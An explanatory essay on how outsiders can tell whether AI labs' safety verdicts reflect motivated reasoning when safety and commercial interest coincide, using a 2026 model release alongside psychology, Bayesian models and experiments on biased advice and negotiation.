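# Detecting motivated reasoning when safety and commercial interest point the same way

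## Motivated reasoning and the case where safety and profit agree

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, while sincerely believing the result. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people judging their own abilities, health or politics, but it can also affect companies assessing the dangers of their own products. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, commonly known as labs, are unusual because they publish long arguments about how dangerous their models might be, and sometimes conclude that the safest course is also the most profitable. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is hard to tell whether they reached it because of the evidence or because of the incentive.

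Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 shows the problem. On June 9, 2026, the company put the model on general sale and described it as made safe for general use. In April it had held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, because hackers could have used it to break into computer networks. About 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure got access at first, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company went in less than three months from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to launching publicly. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, though less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

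According to Anthropic, the safeguards had changed. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. There was substantial evidence that these safeguards worked. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, and found none. One external partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first look. Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

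A reasonable person could look at all this and approve the release. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell such a model once the safeguards were strong enough. But "strong enough" had no numerical threshold, and Anthropic, which would earn money from the release, decided when the safeguards met the standard. Later events did not make the June judgment easier to interpret. Anthropic disabled the model for all customers on June 12 after a US export control directive against access by foreign nationals, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained. It restored the model on July 1. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again gave the safeguards as the reason the company could sell the model to everyone.

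### How labs put a safety judgment on paper

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Most developers of such systems have a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework typically sets risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, stated in advance, at which the lab says it will act, for instance by adding protections or delaying a release.

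A risk report is a lab's written argument about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long chain of reasoning. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it describes how harm could occur and then defends eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. It records that Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

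So the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, writes the argument and can revise the threshold. Outsiders take part, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Every step involves judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety documentation for the November models, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many such documents, still thought most of these decisions were good. He agreed that the model had not reached the next biology threshold but objected to one decision about autonomy. Well-informed outsiders are roughly in this position, often finding the conclusions plausible but the reasoning behind them hard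 to inspect.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The standard psychological account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as any wish about how a piece of reasoning comes out and divides motives into two kinds. An accuracy motive is the wish to be right, whatever the answer, and a directional motive is the wish to reach one particular answer. Both work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. An accuracy motive leads people to use the ones that seem most appropriate, while a directional motive leads them to use the ones most likely to give the answer they want.

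The experiments that Kunda reviewed show both motivated reasoning and its limits. People who were led to believe that caffeine was unhealthy recalled drinking less of it recently than people who heard that it was healthy. In another study, experimenters told extraverts and introverts that one of the two traits was good for them. Both groups saw themselves as more extraverted when extraversion was the useful trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did in every condition. What people already knew about themselves limited how far their self-descriptions shifted toward the trait they wanted to have.

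For risk reports, Kunda's most important conclusion is that people cannot believe something just because they want to. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from earlier work, because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite. Strong enough arguments often lead them to accept a conclusion they dislike.

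A careful argument with real data therefore does not rule out motivated reasoning, since a motivated reasoner needs such an argument. The bias can also be strongest where terms are loosely defined. In one of Kunda's examples, people tend to rate themselves above average, especially on ambiguous traits, but they do so less when the experimenter gives a specific definition of the trait. "Robust enough for a general release" is closer to an ambiguous trait than to a defined one.

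A safety researcher may badly want to get the answer right and also hope that the launch goes ahead. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) prefer to treat the desire for accuracy and the desire for a particular conclusion as separate quantities rather than two ends of one scale. Their review lists material gain among the possible triggers of motivated reasoning, but notes a rival view that gain matters only so far as it affects a person's identity. Gain and identity would be hard to separate at a lab anyway, because many employees presumably have a financial stake and also see themselves as people who make AI safer.

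Wanting to be right gives only limited protection against bias. In the studies Kunda described, people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less prone to several common biases, but only if they expected this before they saw the information. The expectation did not reduce some errors, because people had no better method to switch to. In one study it made judgment worse, because people thought harder and gave weight to irrelevant details.

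### What motivated reasoning is not

Unlike a liar, someone engaged in motivated reasoning believes what they say, so neither a sincere manner nor a leaked private message that repeats the public claim can rule it out. Motivated reasoning also differs from honest error, because its mistakes tend to favour the answer the reasoner wants. A tester who honestly picks a poor test or misreads a result may overstate or understate the danger, and over many judgments one would expect both kinds of mistake. A motivated conclusion may still be true, even if the reasons for reaching it were bad.

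A 2009 US Institute of Medicine report, published by the National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The full definition, reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, also counts career advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues as secondary interests. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* makes explicit that the conflict exists whether or not the influence ever happens. Any lab that decides whether its own product is safe to sell therefore has a conflict of interest, but that alone doesn't show whether its reasoning is motivated.

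Selection is the easiest of these to mistake for motivated reasoning. Suppose people who already think advanced AI can be made safe are more willing to work for a company that builds it. The staff will then hold views that suit the company, even though they held those views before it paid them.

### How an organization can lean when its members do not

Selection also explains how a group can have a bias that none of its members has. Suppose 100 researchers estimate, as honestly as they can, the chance that a certain kind of release leads to serious harm. Fifty say 5% and fifty say 15%, so the average is 10%. If the more worried researchers are a third as likely to take a job at the lab, then three quarters of its staff hold the lower estimate, and the average at the lab is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 15% = 7.5%. Interviewing each employee about his or her integrity would not reveal this bias, because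 every employee gave an honest estimate.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can shift a scientific field without corrupting anyone in it. Scientists in the same field use different methods, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company can fund the scientists who already use those methods, as Zócalo Public Square explains. Where careers depend on merit, the extra output helps these scientists get ahead, and the field shifts toward their methods. Holman and Bruner also found that adding independent funding, the obvious remedy, makes the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions.

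Inside a lab, promotion could have the same effect as funding does in their model. A manager who rewards evaluation teams for finishing on schedule with a usable answer will, over the years, promote people whose methods yield usable answers. The choice of questions also matters. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, list the shaping of research agendas as an effect of industry funding, along with bias in single studies. A lab can honestly test whether its classifiers stop known attacks and still never commission a study of whether waiting six months would make the world safer.

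The lean can also be towards pessimism. A lab with a reputation for worrying about AI may attract people who worry more than most, but it is unlikely to attract people who think that nobody should build such systems. Its staff may therefore overestimate the danger and still underestimate the case for stopping.

### Why open conflict is easier to read

When safety and profit conflict, a company's choice is evidence about its motives. If it gives up sales because of a risk, its stated reason becomes more believable, since a desire for revenue would not have led to that choice. Anthropic's decision in April appears to fit this pattern. It had a finished model that customers would have paid for, and it turned most of them away.

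Even then, the decision is hard to interpret without knowing how much the company sacrificed. A restricted launch can bring publicity and goodwill from governments. A company short of computing capacity also loses less by holding a model back, and the staged rollout of Fable 5 to subscribers in June suggests that capacity was tight. The Straits Times reported that security experts disagreed about whether the April decision was right, with some saying that more researchers should have had access to the model for defensive work.

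There was much less to observe in June, because the safety judgment and the commercial interest both favored a launch. A lab that followed the evidence would have done the same thing as a lab that followed its commercial interest, which is known as observational equivalence. Anthropic did make some visible sacrifices. It set the classifiers stricter than it considered ideal, which frustrated some legitimate users, and it moved most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. But fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard, and the company said it accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could. Because these sacrifices allowed an earlier launch, they are some evidence that Anthropic took misuse seriously but very little evidence on whether it should have launched in June at all.

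Psychology offers no simple way to detect motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s argued that every experiment said to show it could also have a purely cognitive explanation. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. Kunda thought that studying the mechanisms would help settle the matter. Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to distinguish motivated reasoning from other sources of bias as an open question, even in laboratory studies, where the experimenter controls what people know and want.

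### Three convenient conclusions

A convenient conclusion is a risk judgment that also serves the commercial interest of whoever makes it. Labs reach three main kinds.

| Conclusion | Safety reason | Commercial gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe to release" | Tests and safeguards keep the expected harm low | The lab can sell the model now |
| "Dangerous, so restrict access or regulate" | Wide access would help attackers, or developers without safeguards | Prestige for the product, higher costs for rivals, protection from copying |
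| "A careful lab must lead" | Others will build the technology anyway, and less carefully | A standing reason to build and sell the most capable models |

A warning that a model is dangerous and a reassurance that it is safe are opposite judgments, but either can be profitable. Anthropic made both about the same class of model within ten weeks. A critic who attributes the April warning to marketing and the June reassurance to greed may be right about either or both, but no decision Anthropic made could have contradicted the critic's theory.

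Sometimes one measure serves both safety and profit. Fable 5's classifiers block distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's stated reason was that copies made in authoritarian countries could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but any company would also like to stop competitors from copying its best product. Calls for regulation can serve both purposes too. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing while it advocated a global, synchronised mechanism to slow frontier AI. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, but it might also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. In 2026, people openly disagreed about how far such warnings reflected commercial interest.

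The claim that a careful lab must lead is the hardest to check. Testers can attack a classifier and measure how often it fails, but no comparable test shows what other developers would do if a careful lab fell behind or stopped, or whether its presence at the frontier makes them more careful or only faster. The claim can also be used to justify more decisions, since a lab that accepts it has a safety reason for nearly any product that pays for the next model.

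## How little a convenient conclusion proves

Critics often respond to a convenient conclusion by pointing out that someone profits from it. When a lab announces that its new model is safe enough to sell, for example, they reply that of course the lab would think so. Logicians call this an appeal to motive, because it challenges a claim by questioning why someone makes it. The reply has some merit, but it proves much less than critics tend to think.

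### The appeal to motive, step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The lab will earn more if it concludes that its model is safe.
2. People tend to believe what it pays them to believe.
3. So the lab believes that its model is safe because of the money.
4. So the model is probably not safe.

The first step is usually true. The second is true as a tendency, within the limits Kunda described. The third does not follow from them, because a lab earns more by launching whether its model is safe or dangerous, so the incentive is not evidence of which kind of model it has.

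Step 4 is weaker still, because the lab's belief could be true even if money fully explains why the lab holds it. At most, the critic has shown that the belief is not evidence either way, so it should leave our estimate of the danger unchanged.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Suppose an honest assessor passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass is then 4.75 times as probable if the model is safe, so an outsider should multiply the odds of safety by 4.75. If the assessor passes every model regardless, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of assessor are equally likely should expect a pass for 97.5% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Suspicion is therefore a good reason to give a verdict less weight.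 A pass would be evidence of danger only if the lab were more likely to pass dangerous models than safe ones, which hardly anyone alleges.

### Motives on both sides

Motives are also easy to find on the other side. Scott Alexander's blog post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) uses the example of colonising the moon. Supporters may have absorbed decades of science fiction, or work for companies that would win the contracts. Opponents may dislike technology, or care too little about benefits that are years away. In arguments about AI, a critic who calls a release reckless may likewise have built a career on such warnings, raise money from donors who share the fear, or work for a competitor.

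The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2007), thinks each side in a controversy needs a theory of the other side's bias, because onlookers would otherwise wonder why reasonable people with good reasons disagree. He complains that people are not critical enough of these theories. Little and Nunnari (2025) write in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that both sides are usually equally confident that they are reading the evidence rationally and that their opponents are not. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, warned in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that a charge of motivated reasoning becomes circular when the only evidence for the motive is that the belief was useful to the person who held it.

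People with a stake in a question tend to know more about it. Alexander noticed that people treat a stake as a reason to trust someone or to distrust them, depending on which suits their own side. A lab's staff have more to gain from a launch than most outsiders, but they also know the model better. A reader who ignores everything they say because of their stake loses much of what anyone knows about the model.

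Alexander did defend public arguments from bias that give the listener surprising information, put a number on the bias, or point to a less biased source. A patient may not know that a drug's maker ran the study supporting it, and once told, can look for studies by other laboratories. But everyone already knows that Anthropic makes money from Claude, so an accusation of bias there needs a less biased source or a number to be useful, and a number is hard to get even in principle.

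### Little's equivalence result

The political scientist Andrew Little explained why a convenient conclusion proves so little in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. He considers people who want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions. Under a natural way of modelling them, each has what Little calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased reasoner who starts with different beliefs but ends up with the same beliefs as that person, whatever evidence arrives.

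A Bayesian reasoner begins with prior odds, the odds before seeing the evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Someone with a directional motive does the same and then multiplies by one more number, a weight for how desirable the conclusion is:

motivated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive weight

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the weight can just as well sit next to the prior:

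motivated odds = (prior odds × motive weight) × likelihood ratio

The part in brackets is another prior. An unbiased person who started from it would reach the same odds, whatever the evidence.

Two assessors must judge whether a model is dangerous. The first starts at even odds but wants the model to be safe, with a motive weight of 4. The second has no stake but starts at 4 to 1 for safety, perhaps because several earlier models turned out to be harmless. A test then produces evidence of 4 to 1 for danger. That evidence alone would justify the first assessor in putting the chance of danger at 80%, but the motive brings the odds back to even. The second assessor also ends at even odds, because the evidence cancels the prior.

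| Stage | Motivated assessor | Unbiased assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that prior knowledge supports | Even | 4 to 1 for safety |
| Motive weight for safety | 4 | 1 (no motive) |
| Stated odds before the test | 4 to 1 for safety | 4 to 1 for safety |
| Stated odds after the test | Even | Even |
| Stated odds after a second result of the same strength | 4 to 1 for danger | 4 to 1 for danger |

Both assessors state the same odds at every stage. Asking the first assessor for an opinion before the test would not help, because the motive already affects that opinion. The second assessor is realistic, since selection can fill a lab with people like this.

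Multiplying by a weight may look like an arbitrary assumption, but Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, derived it from a trade-off, building on Little's model. The reasoner chooses the belief that brings the most satisfaction, minus a penalty for departing from what the evidence supports. In the simplest case a model is either safe or dangerous. Let p be the probability of safety that the evidence supports, q the probability that the reasoner settles on, and v the satisfaction of believing that the model is safe. For the penalty, Bronnikov uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reasoner therefore maximises

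q·v − [q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = e^v × p/(1 − p). The odds q/(1 − q) are the odds that the evidence supports, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a constant motive weight, e^v. A weight of 4 corresponds to a v of about 1.4.

The same weight shifts uncertain beliefs much further than near-certain ones. With a weight of 4, an assessor whose evidence supports a 50% chance of danger settles on 20%, while one whose evidence supports 99% settles on 96%. Little found a similar pattern in a related model in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), where the distortion grows with the strength of the motive and with the uncertainty that the evidence leaves. Many of the dangers in a lab's risk report are hard to measure, so a motive of ordinary strength could shift estimates of them a lot.

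That article also showed how a wish about one thing can distort beliefs about another. A reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report of corruption may decide that the newspaper is biased, even without caring about newspapers, because this keeps their beliefs consistent. In the same way, people at a lab who want a model to be safe could come to doubt the test that flagged it. But an assessor with honest confidence in the model would also doubt the test, since that confidence makes a faulty test a likelier explanation. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found this ambiguity in most of the research they reviewed. A climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report may be protecting a belief or may sincerely distrust scientists, and the data usually fit both explanations.

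Little's result doesn't help a lab clear itself either. A pattern of judgments that some unbiased reasoner could have produced is not meaningful evidence that the real reasoner had no directional motive. A risk report's conclusions can follow correctly from its starting assumptions even when such a motive shaped those assumptions.

### Where the equivalence stops

The calculation above assumes that the motive acts once, on the conclusion as a whole. In other models, it acts on the evidence. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), it distorts how people process new information. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), preferences change what people take the evidence to mean. In Kahan's model for the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, preferences determine how much weight people give new evidence. If the first assessor applied a weight of 4 separately to each result, the stated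 odds would still be even after the second result, when the unbiased assessor had moved to 4 to 1 for danger.

Staying at even odds does not show that an assessor's reasoning is motivated, because an honest assessor who thought the second test worthless would do the same. Little and Nunnari point out that we cannot judge an update from someone's beliefs before and after seeing some information unless we also know how much that information was worth. Experts on AI safety often disagree about how much a given piece of information is worth.

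Bronnikov notes that a motive may have no unbiased equivalent when people care about the shape of their belief, such as someone who takes satisfaction in being exactly 87% sure of war, but considers this less plausible than a plain wish for one answer. A more useful case is when incentives change while the evidence stays the same. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, models wishful thinkers who treat a payoff like evidence, so a change in their interests can change their beliefs. An unbiased assessor would not react to such a change unless it carried information. Experimenters can test for this difference by controlling what people stand to gain and when they learn of it, but outsiders have no such control over a lab.

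Little and Nunnari think that a motive that affects only the prior is nearly impossible to detect with any design. They also think it is less harmful in the long run, because people with different motives converge as evidence accumulates. In the example, after three independent results that each favor danger by 4 to 1, the evidence would support a 98% chance of danger and the motivated assessor would say 94%. This convergence is less reassuring for a lab that launches a new model every few months, because each model raises a partly new question and there is little evidence yet to correct the prior.

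### Twenty safe verdicts in a row

A long run of convenient conclusions may be stronger evidence of bias than a single one. Suppose an honest assessor would find a model safe 90% of the time and a biased assessor would always find it safe. One "safe" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of bias. Someone who thought the two kinds of assessor equally likely should raise the probability of bias from 50% to about 53%. Likelihood ratios multiply when verdicts are independent, so twenty such "safe" verdicts have a ratio of about 8, which raises the probability of bias from 50% to 89%. Someone who initially put the probability of bias at 10% would raise it to 48% after the same twenty verdicts.

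Real verdicts, however, are not independent. The same team applies similar tests to successive, similar models, and whatever led it to call one model safe will probably lead it to call the next one safe too. If the twenty verdicts covered five families of models, and the first verdict in each family determined the rest, only five observations would be independent and the ratio would be about 1.7. If all twenty depended on a single judgment, such as that the tests would reveal any dangerous ability, the ratio would fall back to 1.1.

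It also matters which verdicts reach the public. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it would land tails about a hundred times, and someone who reported only those flips could make the coin seem to favour tails. If a lab published its safety judgments only when it launched a model, every published verdict would be "safe" whether the lab was honest or biased, so even a hundred of them would have a ratio of exactly 1. Labs do sometimes announce that they are holding a model back, as Anthropic did in April with Mythos Preview, but outsiders cannot tell how many others a lab has quietly delayed or dropped.

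People also disagree about the 90%. Someone who thinks current models are mostly harmless might expect an honest assessor to pass 99% of them, which gives a ratio of only 1.2 for twenty passes. Someone who expects an honest assessor to pass half of them gets a ratio of about a million. The first person would see nothing unusual in the record, while the second would see near-certain proof of bias. They disagree about how dangerous the models are, which is what they wanted to learn from the verdicts. Anyone who does not already share the accuser's view of the risk therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the record.

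An unwelcome verdict is far stronger evidence about whether an assessor is biased than a welcome one. If the biased assessor passes 98% of models instead of all of them, which is slightly more realistic, a "not safe" verdict is five times as probable from the honest assessor, and it would take about nineteen "safe" verdicts to cancel that evidence. The April decision to hold the model back therefore deserves more attention than any single launch, though it is weaker evidence if doing so also benefited the company.

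### What makes a check diagnostic

The same arithmetic can be used to judge any proposed check on a lab. A check is diagnostic only if its expected result depends on whether the lab's judgment follows the evidence or the incentive. The further its likelihood ratio is from 1, the more the check can show. Suppose 80% of honest assessors would pass a check and only 40% of biased ones would. A pass then doubles the odds that the assessor is honest, while a failure triples the odds that the assessor is biased, because 60% of biased assessors would fail and only 20% of honest ones would.

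People often ask how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they favour without asking how well it fits the alternative. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) includes this in its survey of the many habits that psychologists have grouped under confirmation bias. A critic who asks only whether a greedy lab would have called the model safe will conclude that it would, and a defender who asks only about a careful lab may well conclude the same. If both are right, we cannot tell from the verdict which kind of lab gave it.

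Sincere staff and a long, careful argument are weak evidence that a lab is unbiased, since we would expect a biased lab to have both too. An expensive testing programme is evidence only to the extent that a biased lab would have been less willing to pay for it. Checks that don't help tell a biased lab from an unbiased one can still be worth doing. A reader checking a risk report may find a mistake, which needs fixing whether or not the lab is biased.

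### Error and motive

Outsiders might want to know whether a lab's safety judgments are wrong in the convenient direction, or whether a motive is the cause. The word "bias" makes these questions easy to confuse. Hahn and Harris distinguish its everyday sense, a lack of impartiality, from a technical one, a systematic deviation from some standard. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low is biased only in the technical sense.

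Motivated reasoning and error can each occur without the other. Druckman and McGrath describe people who seem to weigh information even-handedly and still reach wrong conclusions. On unusually warm days, people become more inclined to believe in climate change whatever their politics, and a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory influenced both liberals and conservatives. An assessor who is motivated to conclude that a model is safe will still be right whenever the model happens to be safe.

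Most outsiders mainly need to know about the error, because customers, insurers and regulators have to decide how far to rely on a "safe" verdict. If a lab has repeatedly predicted that a safeguard would fail 1% of the time and it has failed 5% of the time, they should expect the next prediction to be too low as well, whether the cause was money, a poor test or a tendency to hire optimists. So a lab cannot answer a demonstrated error by saying that nobody has proved a motive. Error is also easier to establish than directional reasoning, at least where outcomes are visible. Druckman and McGrath's standard for directional reasoning requires documenting both that a person had a directional goal and that they processed information to serve it.

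The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. Druckman and McGrath argue that people who reject information because of a motive will change their minds only if the motive changes or they can satisfy it some other way, while people who doubt the source need evidence that meets their standards. Similarly, a lab with a poor test needs a better one, but if its staff lean towards launching, they may read the better test favourably too, and the lab may need someone else to judge the results. The cause also affects what to expect in future. A faulty test will probably be about as wrong next year as it is now, but an error caused by a financial motive could grow as more money depends on the answer.

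The direction of errors is some evidence of their cause. In the model in *The Fake News Effect*, the direction of people's errors helps predict what they would like to believe. But a test that consistently missed dangerous abilities would also produce errors that always favour a launch.

For the worst risks, a lab's error may not show up until it is too late. Suppose a lab puts the chance that a release leads to catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of getting through twenty releases without a catastrophe is 98% on the lab's figure and 82% on the true one, so a clean record is 1.2 times as likely on the mistaken figure. Outsiders cannot wait for enough releases to show which figure is right. They have to look at smaller judgments that events can contradict sooner, such as how long a safeguard will hold up against attackers, and at whether the lab would have reached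 a different conclusion if that had been more profitable.

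## Experiments that separate motivated from honest judgment

In experiments with volunteers, psychologists and economists have worked around Little's equivalence in two ways. Some give volunteers news that has the same correct interpretation whatever they believed beforehand, and the experimenter knows that interpretation. Others give every volunteer the same evidence and the same incentive, and vary only which comes first.

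### News that should teach nothing

People may distrust unwelcome news because they started from different beliefs, rather than because of motivated reasoning. Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* rules out that explanation by tailoring the news to each person's beliefs.

Participants answered factual questions on political topics. One question gave the US murder rate when Barack Obama became president, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate when he left office. Participants had to give their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came at random from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong. Participants rated the chance that it came from the reliable source.

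Someone who has given an honest median has no reason to trust either message more than the other. The reliable source sends "higher" if the truth is above the median, and the unreliable source sends it if the truth is below. The person considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. This holds whether the person guessed 40 or 80, because each message refers to their own guess. If people still trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, their prior beliefs cannot explain it.

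Thaler analysed about 900 people who preferred one main US party to the other. They rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it, even though accurate ratings improved their chance of a $10 bonus. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was wider among strong partisans. On these topics people also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. Their guesses already tended to lean towards their party, so messages that pushed them further that way were often false. An assessor whose estimates are too optimistic might likewise put most trust in the reports that make those estimates less accurate.

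Nine points is a modest effect. Around the average rating of about 57%, it means that people gave welcome messages roughly 1.45 times the odds they gave unwelcome ones, compared with a weight of 4 for the motivated assessor in the earlier example. But small distortions compound if they affect every new result. After four results, the odds given by two people with opposite wishes would differ by a factor of about 4.4.

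The method depends on the first guess being a true median. If people's first guesses were less partisan than their real views, a later shift towards their party could be honest. Thaler found no sign that people misreported their guesses to earn more, and the result held for guesses exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds people gave.

The method would be harder to use with a lab's safety staff. An experimenter could ask them for their median estimate of how many hours a safeguard will survive attack, then see how much they trust a message saying the true figure is higher or lower. This would measure which way the staff lean, but not whether they had misread any real test, because real tests don't come from sources of known reliability. Little and Nunnari make the same criticism of all experiments of this type.

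### Learning about the payment before or after the evidence

An order test compares judgments made before and after the judge learns which answer pays, and the experimenter can run it without knowing the right answer. The order in which information arrives makes no difference to a Bayesian reasoner, and a sales commission carries no information about the product, so an honest adviser should give the same advice whether they learn of the commission before or after assessing the product.

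Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, had people recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them $1 for recommending investment A. Over 60% of the advisers who learned about the payment before studying the options recommended A, compared with 33% of those who learned about it afterwards. The experimenters then repeated the comparison with options that gave advisers less excuse to choose A.

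| Excuse for recommending A | Learned of the payment first | Learned of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Over 60% | 33% |
| Weaker | 53% | 25% |
| None | About 30% | About 30% |

Every adviser knew about the dollar before making a recommendation. Advisers willing to cheat the client for a dollar could do so in either order, and honest advisers would ignore the dollar in either order, so neither group produces a gap. The gap comes from advisers who would take the dollar only if they could believe that A was the better advice. They found that easier when they knew about the dollar before studying the options than when they had already formed an opinion without it. An order test can therefore separate motivated reasoning from lying, which few other checks can do, but a lab whose staff knowingly lied would pass it.

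When the evidence left no excuse for recommending A, learning about the payment early no longer made advisers more likely to recommend it. About 30% still did, presumably knowing that they were putting their own payment ahead of the client. This fits Kunda's conclusion that people can't reason their way to the answer they want without a justification they could defend to an impartial observer.

However, the gap was about as wide with the weaker excuse as with the good one, and disappeared only when there was no excuse. Three conditions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that making a vague standard slightly more precise may do little to reduce motivated reasoning. Both "safe enough for general release" and "safe enough in view of the red team's findings" leave plenty of room for an excuse. The question of whether a classifier blocked 99% of a fixed list of requests leaves almost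 none. A lab could still lie about the figure, but an outsider with access to the model and the list could rerun the test.

Even in an experiment designed to produce biased advice, advisers who learned about the payment first were only about 1.8 times as likely (60 ÷ 33) to recommend A as those who learned about it later. A single recommendation of A is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the experimenters could detect the bias only because they had many advisers in each group.

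### The lawsuit experiment

Linda Babcock and three colleagues used the idea before the investment study did, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), where pairs of people negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and both negotiators read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They predicted what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral party would think fair. Then they had half an hour to settle. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied, plus heavy legal fees.

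Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony. The others learned it only after they had made their predictions, just before bargaining began. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case. This suggests that reading the testimony as a plaintiff or a defendant pushed their views apart, and that this difference kept them from settling.

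Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers. They again found fewer settlements when people learned their roles first, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. The direction of such results is probably more reliable than their size. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, Paese and Yonker (2001) varied when negotiators in a simulated wage dispute learned their role, and found that some bias remained even among those who learned it last.

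An easier remedy may help people who already know their side. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) ran the lawsuit experiment again, but told some negotiators that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs. According to Autor, this group showed much less bias. Listing the limitations in a risk report might also reduce its writers' bias, if they write the list before they settle on a conclusion.

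### Advisers who choose their own order

Experimenters normally decide what each participant learns first, but staff and managers in a company often decide this for themselves. In experiments with 9,323 people, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let advisers choose what to learn first.

Each adviser recommended product A or product B to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. Before advising, everyone saw the result of one random draw from B. If the draw paid $2, the chance that B was the good version rose to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, and B's chance of paying out became 67%, higher than A's. If the draw paid nothing, the chance that B was the good version fell to a quarter and its chance of paying out to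 50%, lower than A's. The draw therefore determined which product an honest adviser should recommend. Advisers also learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission.

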